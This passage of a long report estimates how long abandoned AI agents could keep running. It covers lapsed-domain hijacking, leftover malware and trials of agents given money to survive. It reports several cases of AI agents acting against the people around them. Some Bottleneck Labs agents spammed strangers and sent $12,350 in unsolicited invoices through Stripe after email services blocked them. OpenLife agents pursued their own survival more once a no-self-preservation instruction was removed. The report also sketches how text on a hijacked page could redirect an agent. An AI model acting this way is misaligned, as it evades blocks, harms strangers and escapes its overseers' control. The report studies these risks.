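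Signatures protected some of the other systems. Linux computers running one company's antivirus program kept checking an abandoned bucket for updates, but they would have rejected any package without the right signature. Some Mac programs also checked the signature on an update, but not on the notice announcing it, so a new owner could have displayed a false notice telling users to download a harmful program themselves. Requests for update notices came from thousands of internet addresses.

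The request counts are a poor guide to the number of programs. A program that checks for updates every five minutes makes about 17,000 requests in two months, so fewer than 500 such programs could account for all 8 million. watchTowr looked for bucket names connected with governments, large companies and popular software, so the buckets weren't a random sample. It also sells a service that finds such weaknesses.

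Most of the senders probably weren't abandoned. They belonged to organisations with technical staff, including some security vendors, but the staff hadn't noticed that their software was contacting an address with no owner. Such a fault seems even less likely to be fixed in an abandoned agent, because nobody is checking it.

The attackers' tools were web shells, small programs that an intruder leaves on a hacked web server to control it later. Many popular web shells secretly reported back to their developers, so that the developers could use servers other people had hacked. Some developers then let their domains lapse, and the reports went to watchTowr instead. One web shell accounted for more than 3,900 hacked sites, and another sent the intruder's password along with the location. The website of the Federal High Court of Nigeria was among those affected.

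Many of these reports came from the browser of someone viewing a page on the hacked site. They show that the tool was still in place, but not that it was doing anything on its own. A forgotten web shell is therefore more like a dormant agent than like one that still runs.

### How criminals have used forgotten names

The watchTowr experiments show what a stranger could have done. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) looked for cases in which strangers had already taken over cloud services through dangling records. The researchers began in 2020 with about 1.5 million web addresses that led to cloud services and belonged to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites. The list grew to 3.1 million over three years. They regularly copied each site and looked for the same suspicious changes on unrelated sites.

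They found 20,904 hijacks, which affected 31% of Fortune 500 companies. Many lasted no more than 15 days, but over a third lasted more than 65 days and some more than a year. In 75% of cases, the hijackers used the site to manipulate search results. They filled it with thousands of pages, mostly about gambling, which search engines ranked highly because of the domain's good reputation.

Frieß and colleagues found hijacks only on cloud services that let customers choose names, not on those where the host assigns names or numeric addresses at random, because an attacker can't easily obtain a particular one. Assigning names at random would therefore prevent most of these hijacks, even after the customer had disappeared.

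The true number of hijacks could be higher, because the method detects only those that visibly change a website. It would probably miss the kind that matters most for agents, in which the hijacker leaves the home page alone and sends harmful replies only to software.

Portal and Burton (2025), of the network security company Infoblox, describe one group behind such attacks in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*. Infoblox calls it Hazy Hawk. They noticed it in February 2025, after the group took over part of the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The address contained the words "azure" and "testapp", so it had probably belonged to a trial application on Microsoft's cloud that the agency later gave up.

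The group had attacked dozens of major organisations since at least December 2023. Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk* names Deloitte, Berkeley and UNICEF among them. The group redirected visitors from these organisations' web addresses to fake antivirus pages and other scams. Portal and Burton were struck that it didn't use such valuable addresses for espionage.

Both studies suggest that the hijackers mainly wanted well-known names. The history society's domain would be little use to them, so a small hobby agent is probably safer from this kind of attack than one that depends on a large company's forgotten test site.

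### Logins that pass to a domain's next owner

A domain can also give its new owner access to accounts at other companies. Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security showed this by buying the domain of a failed start-up (*Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*). The purchase did not give Ayrey the former employees' old emails, but it made it possible to recreate their email addresses and use Google's sign-in service to open their old accounts, including those at ChatGPT, Slack and Zoom, and in personnel systems that held social security numbers.

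This worked because many services recognise a user by email address and company domain, and a buyer of the domain can reproduce both. Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed start-ups for sale and estimated that buying them could give access to over 10 million accounts, assuming ten employees per start-up and ten services per employee. Ayrey tested only one domain, so the estimate is much less certain than the finding that a buyer can get into old accounts.

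Google told Candid.Technology that companies should close out their domains properly, and that other services should recognise users by a unique account identifier, which doesn't pass to a domain's new owner. But an engineer whom Ayrey quotes said this identifier changes in about 0.04% of logins, which would lock out hundreds of one company's genuine users every week. Google declined to fix the problem in October 2024, then reopened the case in December and said it was working on a solution.

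The danger is greatest when a company shuts down without anyone closing its accounts. Even a careful liquidator could create this danger by selling the domain before closing the accounts connected to it.

### PlugX kept running without its operators

Abandoned malware is the nearest thing to a record of active software outliving its operators. An important difference from an abandoned agent is that, although the criminals who controlled the malware have gone, the owner of the infected computer usually still uses the machine and pays for its electricity. The malware keeps running without its operators paying any bills, and it doesn't need a hosted language model.

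PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. In about 2020, somebody made a version that spreads between machines by copying itself onto USB drives. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how the security company Sekoia paid $7 in September 2023 to obtain the IP address that this version contacts for commands. Sekoia used the address to run a sinkhole, a server that records contacts from infected machines without sending them commands.

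Over six months, 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted the sinkhole, about 90,000 to 100,000 of them on any one day. The daily figure better reflects how many machines were infected, because many internet providers regularly change a household's address, so the six-month total can count one machine many times. The daily figure is still approximate, since several infected machines can share an address.

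Sekoia, as quoted by Security Affairs, was counting these machines almost four years after the worm's launch. The count shows how long the worm lasted, but not how quickly infections declined. Some of the machines may have been infected recently, since the worm was still spreading by USB drive.

Whoever held the address could have controlled the infected machines. Aimé and Meslay warn that a "dead" botnet, a network of infected machines that has lost its operators, can be put to new use. The same weakness also allowed the machines to be cleaned remotely. One reply from the server could make PlugX delete itself, although the malware would remain on any infected USB drive. Sekoia offered the method to national authorities and let them decide whether to use it. France began a clean-up in July 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports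 that the operation disinfected machines in several countries.

### Conficker declined by about a third a year

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) is the best source on how quickly an abandoned network of infected machines declines. It covers Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 new domain names a day to get instructions. A later version generated 50,000 possible names a day. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking these names before the criminals could use them. The criminals lost control of most of the machines and eventually abandoned the network.

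About six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected. Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to analyse 62 countries. They counted the addresses seen in an average hour, which largely avoids counting a machine again when its address changes.

Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. If *H* is the number of infected machines at the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline, the number left after *t* weeks is *H*e^(−γ*t*). At the median rate of 0.009, 37% of the remaining infections disappeared each year. The last two columns of the table are calculated from this formula.

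| Country | Decline per year | Time to halve | Share left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 23% | About 2 years 8 months | 46% |
| Median | 37% | About 1 year 6 months | 25% |
| Fast | More than 50% | Less than a year | Less than 13% |

Some countries had national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in those countries. The comparison involved only a handful of such countries, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Providers may also have ignored the warnings because Conficker no longer seemed dangerous.

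By contrast, the company managers in Koomey and Taylor's study removed most of their comatose servers within a year of seeing the figures. They were paying for those servers and could switch them off, whereas a national centre had to go through an internet provider to reach a household whose computer seemed to work normally.

Most abandoned AI agents should disappear faster than Conficker did. The worm could infect new machines to replace those it lost, and it disabled updates and antivirus programs that might have removed it. Most agents do neither, and most run on services that someone has to pay for. The closest comparison to Conficker is an agent that runs its own copy of a model on an office computer that somebody else keeps switched on.

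An abandoned infection may also make a computer easier to take over again. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's records with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous network, and found that 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in Conficker's. A stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6%. The overlap doesn't prove that one infection led to the other, since a badly maintained computer is likely to catch both.

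### How an abandoned agent could be captured

An agent reads far more from outside its machine than most programs do, so a lapsed domain could affect it in several ways. Suppose the history society's agent consults a style guide on a local museum's website, uses an add-on made by a small start-up, and takes requests by email from the society's secretary.

| What lapses | What the new owner could do | Nearest evidence |
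|---|---|---|
| The museum's domain | Change the text the agent reads | Appliances that requested their settings from a lapsed bucket |
| The start-up's download address | Supply a harmful update, unless the agent's machine checks signatures | Software that requested updates from lapsed buckets |
| The domain of the secretary's email address | Write to the agent as the secretary | Ayrey's recreated email addresses |
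| The society's own domain | Receive the agent's mail and perhaps reset its passwords | Ayrey's logins to former employees' accounts |

The evidence is strongest for updates. An agent's gateway is ordinary software, so an unsigned update from a lapsed address would endanger it as it would any other program.

The evidence for the other routes is less direct. A language model might obey a sentence on a web page telling it to forward somebody's mail, which an ordinary program would usually ignore, so a new owner might need only plain text to redirect an agent. Success would depend on how well the model resisted such instructions and on what the gateway allowed it to do. Checking signatures on software packages wouldn't help, because the agent would be reading an ordinary page or email.

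The only direct link to AI in these experiments is Ayrey's access to former employees' ChatGPT accounts. People had used those accounts, and the finding doesn't show that Ayrey gained control of a running agent. The idea that someone could take over an abandoned agent is therefore an inference from how other software behaves. It is plausible because the machines in these experiments accepted a name's new owner without human approval.

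A buyer is less likely to take over an agent through the society's domain if one card pays for both, because the agent and the domain usually survive or fail together. In the earlier example of the cancelled card, AWS had deleted the agent's files by July. If the domain came up for renewal in September, a buyer would find no agent left to take over, though some of its accounts might still exist. The danger is greater if somebody else pays for the domain, such as a former treasurer whose card expires while the teacher's card still pays for the agent.

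The museum's and the start-up's addresses can lapse at any time, whether or not the teacher's card still works. Another organisation's failure therefore seems the more likely way for an abandoned agent that is still running to be taken over. An attentive operator might hear that the start-up had closed and remove its add-on, but an abandoned agent has no one to do this.

A dormant agent is more exposed through its operator's own email domain. Anyone who controls that domain might be able to reset the password for the operator's account with the model provider, buy credits and restart the agent. The first-failure principle still applies, but a stranger who wants the agent's logins has a reason to replace whatever it lacks. Some dormant agents would be easier to restart because they already accept start requests from unverified senders.

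A police force or security company that took over an address from which an abandoned agent received instructions could also tell the agent to shut itself down, much as the authorities did with PlugX. This would be less reliable with an agent, because PlugX has a built-in command for deleting itself, while a language model might not follow the instruction.

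## Trials of AI agents given money and left to run

Once an abandoned agent has used up its operator's money, it can keep running only if a stranger pays or it earns enough itself. Since late 2024, several groups have given agents money and told them to survive or make a profit, to test whether they can support themselves.

Qu and colleagues count failed attempts among the costs that an agent's revenue must cover. This matters because most of what these agents spent went on work that nobody bought.

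### OpenLife's six agents

OpenLife is the fullest record of agents trying to fund themselves from their own earnings. Masumori and colleagues gave each agent $600 and no task except to keep itself running, and an agent that spent everything counted as dead. Two agents, sami and uro, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent called "me" used GPT-5.4, and nyx used a small open-weight model running locally.

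The first agent, sami, started on 27 March 2026, and the published record runs to mid-June. None of the six agents earned enough to keep running, so from 9 May the researchers gave them $15 a day. The $5 sale of a book of essays came only on sami's 85th day and equaled eight hours of the allowance.

The researchers had also made the agents more likely to try to keep themselves running than an ordinary abandoned agent. OpenClaw, the program they built on, came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The researchers removed that instruction in late April, and the agents then started many more activities without being prompted. The team made other changes around the same time, so it can't tell how much of the increase came from the change in instructions. An abandoned agent that still had the original instruction might never have tried to earn money.

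Masumori and colleagues give two reasons why the agents failed to earn money: the internet offers agents few ways to make it, and a model good at solving problems people give it was much worse at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. Six agents, with at most two running on the same model, are too few to show which model coped best.

### What five-minute wake-ups cost

The agent sami spent 85% of its daily budget on five-minute wake-ups, according to *Week 1*, a post on its own blog (sami openlife, 2026). After a week, the agent had $499 left.

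A timer that wakes an agent every five minutes goes off 288 times a day. At 5 cents each time, these wake-ups alone would cost $14.40 a day and use up $600 in six weeks. Waking every 30 minutes would cost $2.40 a day, and the money would last more than eight months. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

An attentive operator would probably notice a bill like that within days. An abandoned agent can correct the problem only if it is allowed to change its own timer, which the OpenLife agents eventually did.

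### The barriers to earning

Phone checks, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) and unreliable logins hindered the agents, so the researchers opened accounts for them, repaired faults and made changes the agents requested. When GitHub banned sami in its first week, one collaborator set up a replacement code server and another supplied a cloud machine.

Having an account didn't guarantee the agent an income. The table combines information from several of the agent's posts, mainly *What Happens When an AI Agent Tries to Get a Job* (2026), by sami openlife, and *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife.

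| Way of earning | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Rewards for fixing code on GitHub | More than 30 rival submissions, mostly from other agents, and no reply after four days |
| NEAR, a job market for agents | 17 to 29 rival bidders per job; every bid failed |
| Claw Earn, which pays for small tasks | Every available task required at least 1,000 followers or similar social media figures |
| Articles on dev.to and Zenn | Both sites suspended the account without giving a reason |
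| ClawGig, another job market | No work came |

An early bid on NEAR failed because nobody had set up an account to receive the payment. The market was also tiny, with 931 agents and a total volume of $16,300, according to *Where Can an AI Agent Actually Earn Money in 2026?* (2026), by sami openlife. That averages about $17.50 per agent over the market's whole history, little more than one day of the OpenLife allowance.

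People showed some interest in the agent's life story. Its news summaries got between zero and three views each, while an essay about losing its memory every 30 minutes got more than 200. The book that sold was also about being an AI. This kind of income depends partly on novelty, so it would be hard for thousands of abandoned agents to cover their costs this way.

### Did one agent support itself?

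A popular article, Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, makes OpenLife sound much more impressive. It says that the researchers "walked away", five agents ran out of money and shut down, and sami survived by finding work and selling books. The article warns that it relies on a single thread on X.

The research paper contradicts most of this. The researchers supervised the agents throughout and could stop any of them. They were paying to keep the agents running, including sami, and the project was still going in mid-June. Some of the other agents may have stopped over the summer, but nothing in sami's record up to June suggests that its earnings kept it running afterwards.

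The agent's blog gives another set of figures. On day 79, the agent reported that it had spent about $2,370 and earned $50, all from building a bot for "an early client" in its second week. Masumori and colleagues describe the later $5 sale as the first income an agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned. Both accounts could be true if someone on the project arranged the $50 job, though neither account includes this.

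The spending figure is harder to accept. It equals exactly 79 days at $30 a day, so the agent probably multiplied a daily budget by its age instead of adding up bills. Under the terms described in the paper, sami would have received $600 and then $15 a day from 9 May, or about $1,140 by day 79. The first-week post also fits those terms better. At that week's rate of spending, $600 would have lasted until about 8 May, the day before the allowance began.

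Even if we count both payments and use the lower estimate of spending, sami earned about 5% of its costs.

The project had some reason to seek publicity. Masumori works for Their Inc., a company that builds services for AI agents, and on its sixth day the agent announced in *Day 6*, by sami openlife, that it had become a founding member. However, the paper openly discloses the subsidy, and a team seeking publicity would have gained more by reporting that an agent had covered its own costs.

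### Spore.fun

Agents in an earlier experiment, Spore.fun, held far more money, but they got it from speculators. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which rents out sealed hardware, launched the experiment on 25 December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) followed it in *Spore in the Wild*, using the agents' posts, blockchain records and two interviews with the developers.

The rules were as follows:

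1. A new agent issues its own meme coin, a token that people buy mainly in the hope that its price will rise.
2. It promotes the coin on X and pays for its computing from the money it raises.
3. If the market values all its coins together at $500,000, the agent may create offspring, each with slightly altered settings and a coin of its own.
4. If it misses that target within a set time, such as 14 days, it destroys itself and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

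The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations: two, then six, then four, then one. By May 2025 only the original was still running. On 18 May its wallet held $114,072.

The rules required an unsuccessful agent to destroy itself even if it could afford another year of computing, and an abandoned agent doesn't normally have a rule like this. Hu and Rong don't give a cause of death for each descendant, so we can't separate those that ran out of money from those that missed the target. We therefore can't conclude that agents with their own money nearly always die within five months.

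The original's balance is more informative, since it would pay for about 20 years of operation at OpenLife's $15 a day. But it is one agent's balance on one day, and it might have fallen quickly if part of it was in meme coins. The agent was also the first of its kind, which probably brought it attention that later agents couldn't count on. Hu and Rong found that sudden enthusiasm among buyers mattered more to the early agents' prospects than anything in their design.

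Hu and Rong report that Terminal of Truths, another agent from that period, obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and that a meme coin associated with it briefly reached a value of $1 billion. Like the Spore.fun agents, it attracted money by generating excitement rather than by providing a service. Agents can get money this way, but they need a continuing supply of new buyers to have a steady income.

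People did not leave the Spore.fun agents alone either. Automated traders known as snipers bought new coins the moment they appeared, which drove away ordinary buyers and ruined the early launches. The developers twice changed how agents issued coins, and later generations depended on those changes. The developers also kept a switch that could shut down any agent. X could cut off an agent's main way of finding buyers, and it required a phone number from accounts that used its developer tools. If the developers had disappeared, the original agent might have kept running on its savings for years, but its descendants would have had to deal with the snipers without the developers' help.

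### Automaton

In February 2026 Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source agent that has to pay for its own computing. In the project's description, *Automaton*, Conway Research calls it the first AI that can "earn its own existence". An Automaton creates a wallet and buys servers and model use from Conway Cloud, which doesn't require a human account. This removes some of the barriers that the OpenLife agents met, but it doesn't help an Automaton find customers.

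As its balance falls, the program spends less by switching to a cheaper model, waking less often and dropping tasks that aren't essential. It stops when the balance reaches zero, but its creator can add money with a single command. A forgotten agent designed like this could last considerably longer on the same balance than one that keeps spending at its usual rate.

The project's description covers the design but gives no survival figures. A few days after the launch, Christopher (2026) wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at scale. The article also reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thinks agents that go longer between human checks are a move in the wrong direction.

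Wen said that thousands of Automatons were running. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), they were repeatedly checking GitHub for new versions. This shows that the programs were running but not that they were earning money. Wen was also loading $1,000 of server credits at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and had reached the limit on several personal credit cards, so a human was paying much of the bill at the time. Wen expected most attempts to fail and was vague about which ways of making money worked, saying that successful agents wouldn't reveal their methods. That may be true, but Wen gave no figures to support the claim that the agents could pay for themselves.

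Tiphis, an agent on Conway Cloud, published its own account, *Surviving as an AI Agent*. It introduces itself as Fortune Cat and says it had been running for more than 230 hours and had $7.61 left. It lists "revenue models that actually work" but doesn't report any income, and it ends by asking for tips. It also reports that all 371 agents it had created were dead. These were temporary workers for particular tasks, so their deaths don't show how often an agent fails to support itself.

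### The "build or die" graveyard

A platform called build or die published more detailed accounts. Customers paid a deposit, and each agent received a virtual machine, a wallet and a web address where it could sell small services, such as providing cryptocurrency prices. When the deposit ran out, the owner had 24 hours to add money before the platform took the machine away. An abandoned agent would have lost its machine much sooner there than at an ordinary cloud host.

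*The Graveyard*, the platform's list of ended agents, had 66 entries in May 2026. The entries cover several kinds of ending. Of the first 20, six are labelled "budget exhausted", five are labelled "user killed", and nine have neither label. At least two, Pool Test Bot and qwentest, seem to have been tests of the software. The list leaves out agents that were still running, so it can't be used to calculate a death rate.

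Some of the agents clearly failed commercially. An agent called base-bridge woke 950 times and, according to its epitaph, had no callers before its budget ran out. Another, site-where, spent $2.61 on a plan for a website that would pay people $5 to watch advertisements.

The platform's accounts are better evidence about earnings. *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026), from build or die, reports that the platform's eight highest-spending agents spent a total of $51.73 over 37 days and 3,268 wake-ups. That is 1.6 cents per wake-up, or about 17 cents per agent per day. Most paid services cost one cent per call, so an agent needed about 17 paid calls a day to break even.

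None of the listed services came close to breaking even. The busiest, which tracked transfers between blockchains, had received 32 calls. If every caller paid, it earned 32 cents, again about 5% of its costs, which were $6.96. In a later snapshot, build or die's *Live Bots*, 14 agents had woken 10,906 times and received 324 calls. At the same average cost, they would have spent about $170. At a cent each, the calls would have brought in at most $3.24.

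Much of that income also came from other agents on the platform. Payments between agents only move money that people deposited, and both agents still have to pay for model use. One agent might cover its costs with income from the others for a while, but the group will eventually run out of money without outside customers.

The platform build or die assured customers that agents covering their own costs would "live indefinitely", but by October 2026 it described its first season as offline. The agent it showcased had received 49 paid calls from other agents in 26 days. Consistent with the first-failure principle, an agent that had covered its costs would still have lost its machine when the platform stopped, unless someone had moved it elsewhere in time.

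According to *build or die*, Raven's launch announcement, the platform had 23 agents, 13 of which were already dead. The maker was selling the service, and the idea of agents fighting for their lives was part of the appeal. Deaths were good publicity, so the maker wasn't necessarily reluctant to report so many.

### Stronger models in real businesses

The agents in these trials mostly used models from early 2026 or before. Trials of real businesses have not yet shown that newer models do better, though it would be reasonable to expect them to.

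In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs describes giving the model a working iPhone app with 61 users and telling it to grow the business. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the business had lost $447. The money available to the model fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

The company then gave seven models $300 each and three days to make as much money as they could. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), by Bottleneck Labs, reports that they made nothing apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. They used about $2,800 of model time, or roughly $133 per agent per day. Most put themselves to sleep for more than half the trial, one for over 40 hours without a break.

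The latest results come from Andon Labs, which tests agents in real and simulated businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* covers 15 online businesses started by Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the trial began on 30 November and that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and no human help.

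All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's five lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing. Claude's made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini's made one sale and lost $256. If these figures leave out the cost of the models, the actual losses were larger. Astra's losses were smallest largely because it spent little. Spending little would also help an agent whose only goal was to last as long as possible, because doing nothing costs less than running a business that fails.

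Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of physical shops, which did attract paying customers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April with human staff. Good Morning America reported on a shop in San Francisco.

| Trial | Length | Sales | Costs or losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing iPhone app | 24 hours | $0 in new revenue | Lost $447 |
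| Seven agents starting businesses | 72 hours | $0 | About $3,200 spent, including model use |
| Fifteen online businesses | 77 hours | 12 sales | Lost $2,742 in total |
| Stockholm café | About four weeks | $5,700 | More than $16,000 spent |
| San Francisco shop | First weeks of trading | $2,000 | About $15,000 on stock, plus rent of about $7,500 a month |

The café was the best earner in the table, with enough sales to cover OpenLife's daily allowance for a year. But it needed baristas, premises and a $21,000 budget. Some of its spending was on setup, so a longer trial might produce better results.

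The online trials are also too short to show that an agent could never make a profit, since few human businesses would make one in three days. But the trials do suggest that an agent starting with a few hundred dollars and no customers could easily run out of money before finding any.

Models do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine business with an average of $15,515. The simulation supplies customers, and no website bans the agent, so it omits much of what made sami fail. But in *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five agents each managed 20 simulated machines for 180 days, and four did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules.

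### Earning by annoying people

Some of Bottleneck Labs' agents used illegitimate business methods. One based on Qwen 3.8 checked strangers' code without being asked. When its email services blocked it for sending too many messages, it sent invoices through the payment company Stripe, which would email the recipients itself. It billed people $12,350 in total. An agent based on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses from job seekers' public posts and advertised a résumé service to them so persistently that one recipient started a public thread to complain.

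Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when complaints arrived and cancelled the invoices. If the operator had been dead, the email and payment companies would have been the main obstacle to the agents continuing, and the Qwen agent had already responded to one blocked route by trying another. None of the invoices brought in money, but a few careless recipients might have paid if Bottleneck Labs hadn't intervened. So an agent that can't support itself honestly might still keep running by dishonest means until it lost its payment account.

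Others can also exploit the agent. In OpenLife, the agent liv accepted a key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. An agent looking for work has to deal with strangers, which gives them more chances to take it over.

### How little a frugal agent would need

Much of the shortfall in these trials came from the cost of running the agents. On build or die, a lightly active agent with a cheap model cost $3 to $15 a month, while a busy one with a leading model could cost $200 to $2,000. The history society's agent spends 25 cents a day on its model. At that rate, sami's $5 sale would cover 20 days of model use, and the disputed $50 job would cover 200.

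The agent sami used hundreds of dollars' worth of model time to earn very little. A cheaper agent does less work and has less to sell. The agents on build or die cost only 17 cents a day but earned a small fraction of that. Shi and colleagues found that their models ranked differently when they measured returns per dollar of model use, so the strongest model isn't always the most likely to cover its costs.

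Projects of this kind have cut costs more reliably than they have earned money. *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* (2026), by Dutch AI Agents, describes a project that dropped two of its agents and reduced its computing costs to about €1 a day. In May its wallet held about $114, enough for nearly four months, but the balance alone doesn't show whether customers or the project's owners added the money above the original $100.

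Almost all these trials started agents with no income, but an operator might leave behind a business that already earned some. Suppose the retired teacher's agent also wrote a local history newsletter with 20 subscribers paying $2 a month. That $40 would comfortably cover the model and a small machine. If the readers behaved like the subscribers in Einav and colleagues' study, only about 2% of the original group would leave in a typical month. The money would normally go into the teacher's bank account, and the agent's bills would come out of it. The agent could cover its costs without finding new customers, at least until the bank learned of the death and froze the account.

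## Calculating how long an abandoned agent would last

An agent stops when the first thing it needs fails, so its lifetime *T* is the shortest of several lifetimes:

*T* = min(*T*(money), *T*(host), *T*(model), *T*(credentials), *T*(software))

Each term is the time until that input fails. A few are fixed in advance, such as the time until prepaid credits expire. Most of the others, such as the time until a colleague cancels a company card, can only be estimated as a chance of failure per year.

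### Adding up the yearly risks

The simplest calculation assumes that each input has a constant failure rate, however long it has lasted, and that inputs fail independently. If the yearly failure rates are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the chance that the agent is still running after *t* years is e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)*t*). Its mean lifetime is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) years.

Suppose the agent's funding fails at a rate of 0.3 a year, its model at 0.7 and its credentials at 0.5. The model's rate implies an average life of 17 months, close to that of a typical commercial model. The other two rates are guesses. Together the rates add up to 1.5 a year, so the agent lasts eight months on average. It has a 22% chance of running for a full year and a 5% chance of running for two.

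The mean of eight months is less than half the average life of the model, which is the shortest-lived of the three inputs. Strengthening only one input has a limited effect. If the credentials never failed, the mean would rise only to 12 months, because the agent could still lose its model or run out of money.

### Connected failures and fixed dates

The formula counts some events twice. The retired teacher pays both the host and the model provider with one card, so its cancellation should be counted once. Adding 0.3 for each bill instead of once would cut the estimate from eight months to under seven. An agent whose inputs tend to fail together generally lasts longer than the formula predicts from their separate rates.

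The simple sum also underestimates how long an agent with a backup model would last. Two models from different providers, each with a failure rate of 0.7 a year, would provide access for about 26 months on average, compared with 17 months for one model.

Rates also change over time. A bank may approve charges for years and then freeze the account within days of learning about a death. Models are retired and credits expire on set dates. If an agent must stop after *D* years and its other risks add up to a constant rate of λ per year, its mean lifetime is (1 − e^(−λ*D*))/λ years. If those other risks total 1.5 per year and the agent's credits expire after one year, the mean is about six months.

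Average failure rates can also mislead because some agents last longer than others. Suppose half of all abandoned agents fail at a rate of 3 a year and half at 0.3. Using the average rate of 1.65 gives a mean lifetime of seven months, but the true mean is 22 months. After a year, about 94% of the agents still running would be from the group with the lower failure rate. A typical abandoned agent could therefore stop within months while a minority kept running for years.

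### Runway and endowment

An agent's runway is how long its money will last at its present rate of spending, calculated by dividing its balance by its daily cost. OpenLife's $600 would last 40 days at $15 a day. The history society's agent spends only 25 cents a day on its model, and a small OVHcloud server cost $5.35 a month in November 2026, according to VPSLedger's *Hetzner 2026 price changes* (2026). At those prices, $600 in a bank account would last nearly four years.

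An endowment is a sum large enough for its returns, or falling costs, to pay for a service indefinitely. If *C* is the yearly cost, *r* the yearly return after inflation and *g* the yearly fall in cost, the endowment needed is:

*E* = *C*/(*r* + *g*)

An agent that costs $15 a day to run costs $5,475 a year. If its funds earn 4% a year and its costs stay constant, it needs about $137,000 to run indefinitely. If its costs instead fall 30% a year, it needs only about $16,000.

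A 4% return after inflation is fairly optimistic, and at 2% the required endowment doubles. The original Spore.fun agent's $114,072 is a little less than the endowment required at 4%, but at that return it would cover $15 a day for about 46 years.

Digital preservationists have used this kind of calculation for years. DSHR's Blog (2017), written by the preservation specialist David Rosenthal, describes a calculator that estimates the money needed to store a terabyte of data "for ever", defined as 100 years. Rosenthal acknowledges that it assumes interest rates stay constant and storage prices fall at a constant rate, although both rates have varied. It also covers only storage, which is roughly a third of the lifetime cost of preserving data.

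The amount of money an agent needs depends a good deal on whether its costs keep falling at the same rate. If they fell 30% a year for five years and then stopped falling, the agent would need about $33,000. With the $16,000 endowment, it would run out of money in its ninth year.

The history society's agent costs about $155 a year, so the interest on roughly $3,900 at 4% could in principle cover its costs. Many retired people have that much in a bank account. The money would have to stay there, though, because the two model providers' credits expire after a year, and OpenAI also limits each customer's credit balance.

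### Do costs fall for an agent nobody updates?

New models often cost much less than old ones, but an abandoned agent normally keeps using the model its operator chose. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed GPT-4's June 2023 version at $30 per million input tokens, 150 times the price of GPT-5.6 Luna. In November, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 4.1 at $15, compared with $4 for Opus 5.5.

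Providers sometimes cut the price of an existing model. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI reduced the price of Luna by roughly 80% and the price of Terra, the mid-range version, by 20%. An abandoned agent that used Luna would immediately have become much cheaper to run. But Sol, the strongest version, got no cut that day, and nobody can count on a similar reduction every year. The $16,000 endowment therefore depends on a person or program that keeps moving the agent to cheaper models, which an abandoned agent usually lacks.

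The German host Hetzner raised prices for existing and new servers on 1 April 2026, citing higher operating and hardware costs (Hetzner, 2026). The monthly price of one common machine, the CPX22, rose by a third, from €5.99 to €7.99. If costs rise every year by more than the endowment earns, *r* + *g* is negative and no endowment is large enough to keep the agent running indefinitely.

On 15 June Hetzner raised prices again, and heise online's *Up to 200 percent* reports that some virtual servers tripled in price. Hetzner said that this time existing customers would keep their old terms unless they changed the size of their server. A neglected agent would have kept paying €7.99 for its CPX22, while a new customer paid €19.49. VPSLedger calculates that an agent trying to save money by moving from the larger CPX32 to the CPX22 would have raised its monthly bill by €5.50.

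### Arweave's storage endowment

Arweave is a network that stores files permanently for a single payment. According to Permaweb Journal, whose publisher, ar.io, builds on Arweave, about 5% of the payment goes straight to the miners, who store the data. The other 95% enters a shared endowment that pays them over time. At least 20 independent computers keep a copy of each file.

An Arweave customer pays for 200 years of storage at current prices. Arweave assumes that storage costs will fall 0.5% a year. If the endowment earns no interest, the endowment formula gives *C*/0.005, or 200 times the yearly cost *C*.

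That assumption is very cautious, because costs have fallen much faster in the past. One Permaweb Journal article puts the past decline at 38% a year, and another puts it at 30.57%. If costs kept falling 30% a year, a little over three years' worth of payments would be enough.

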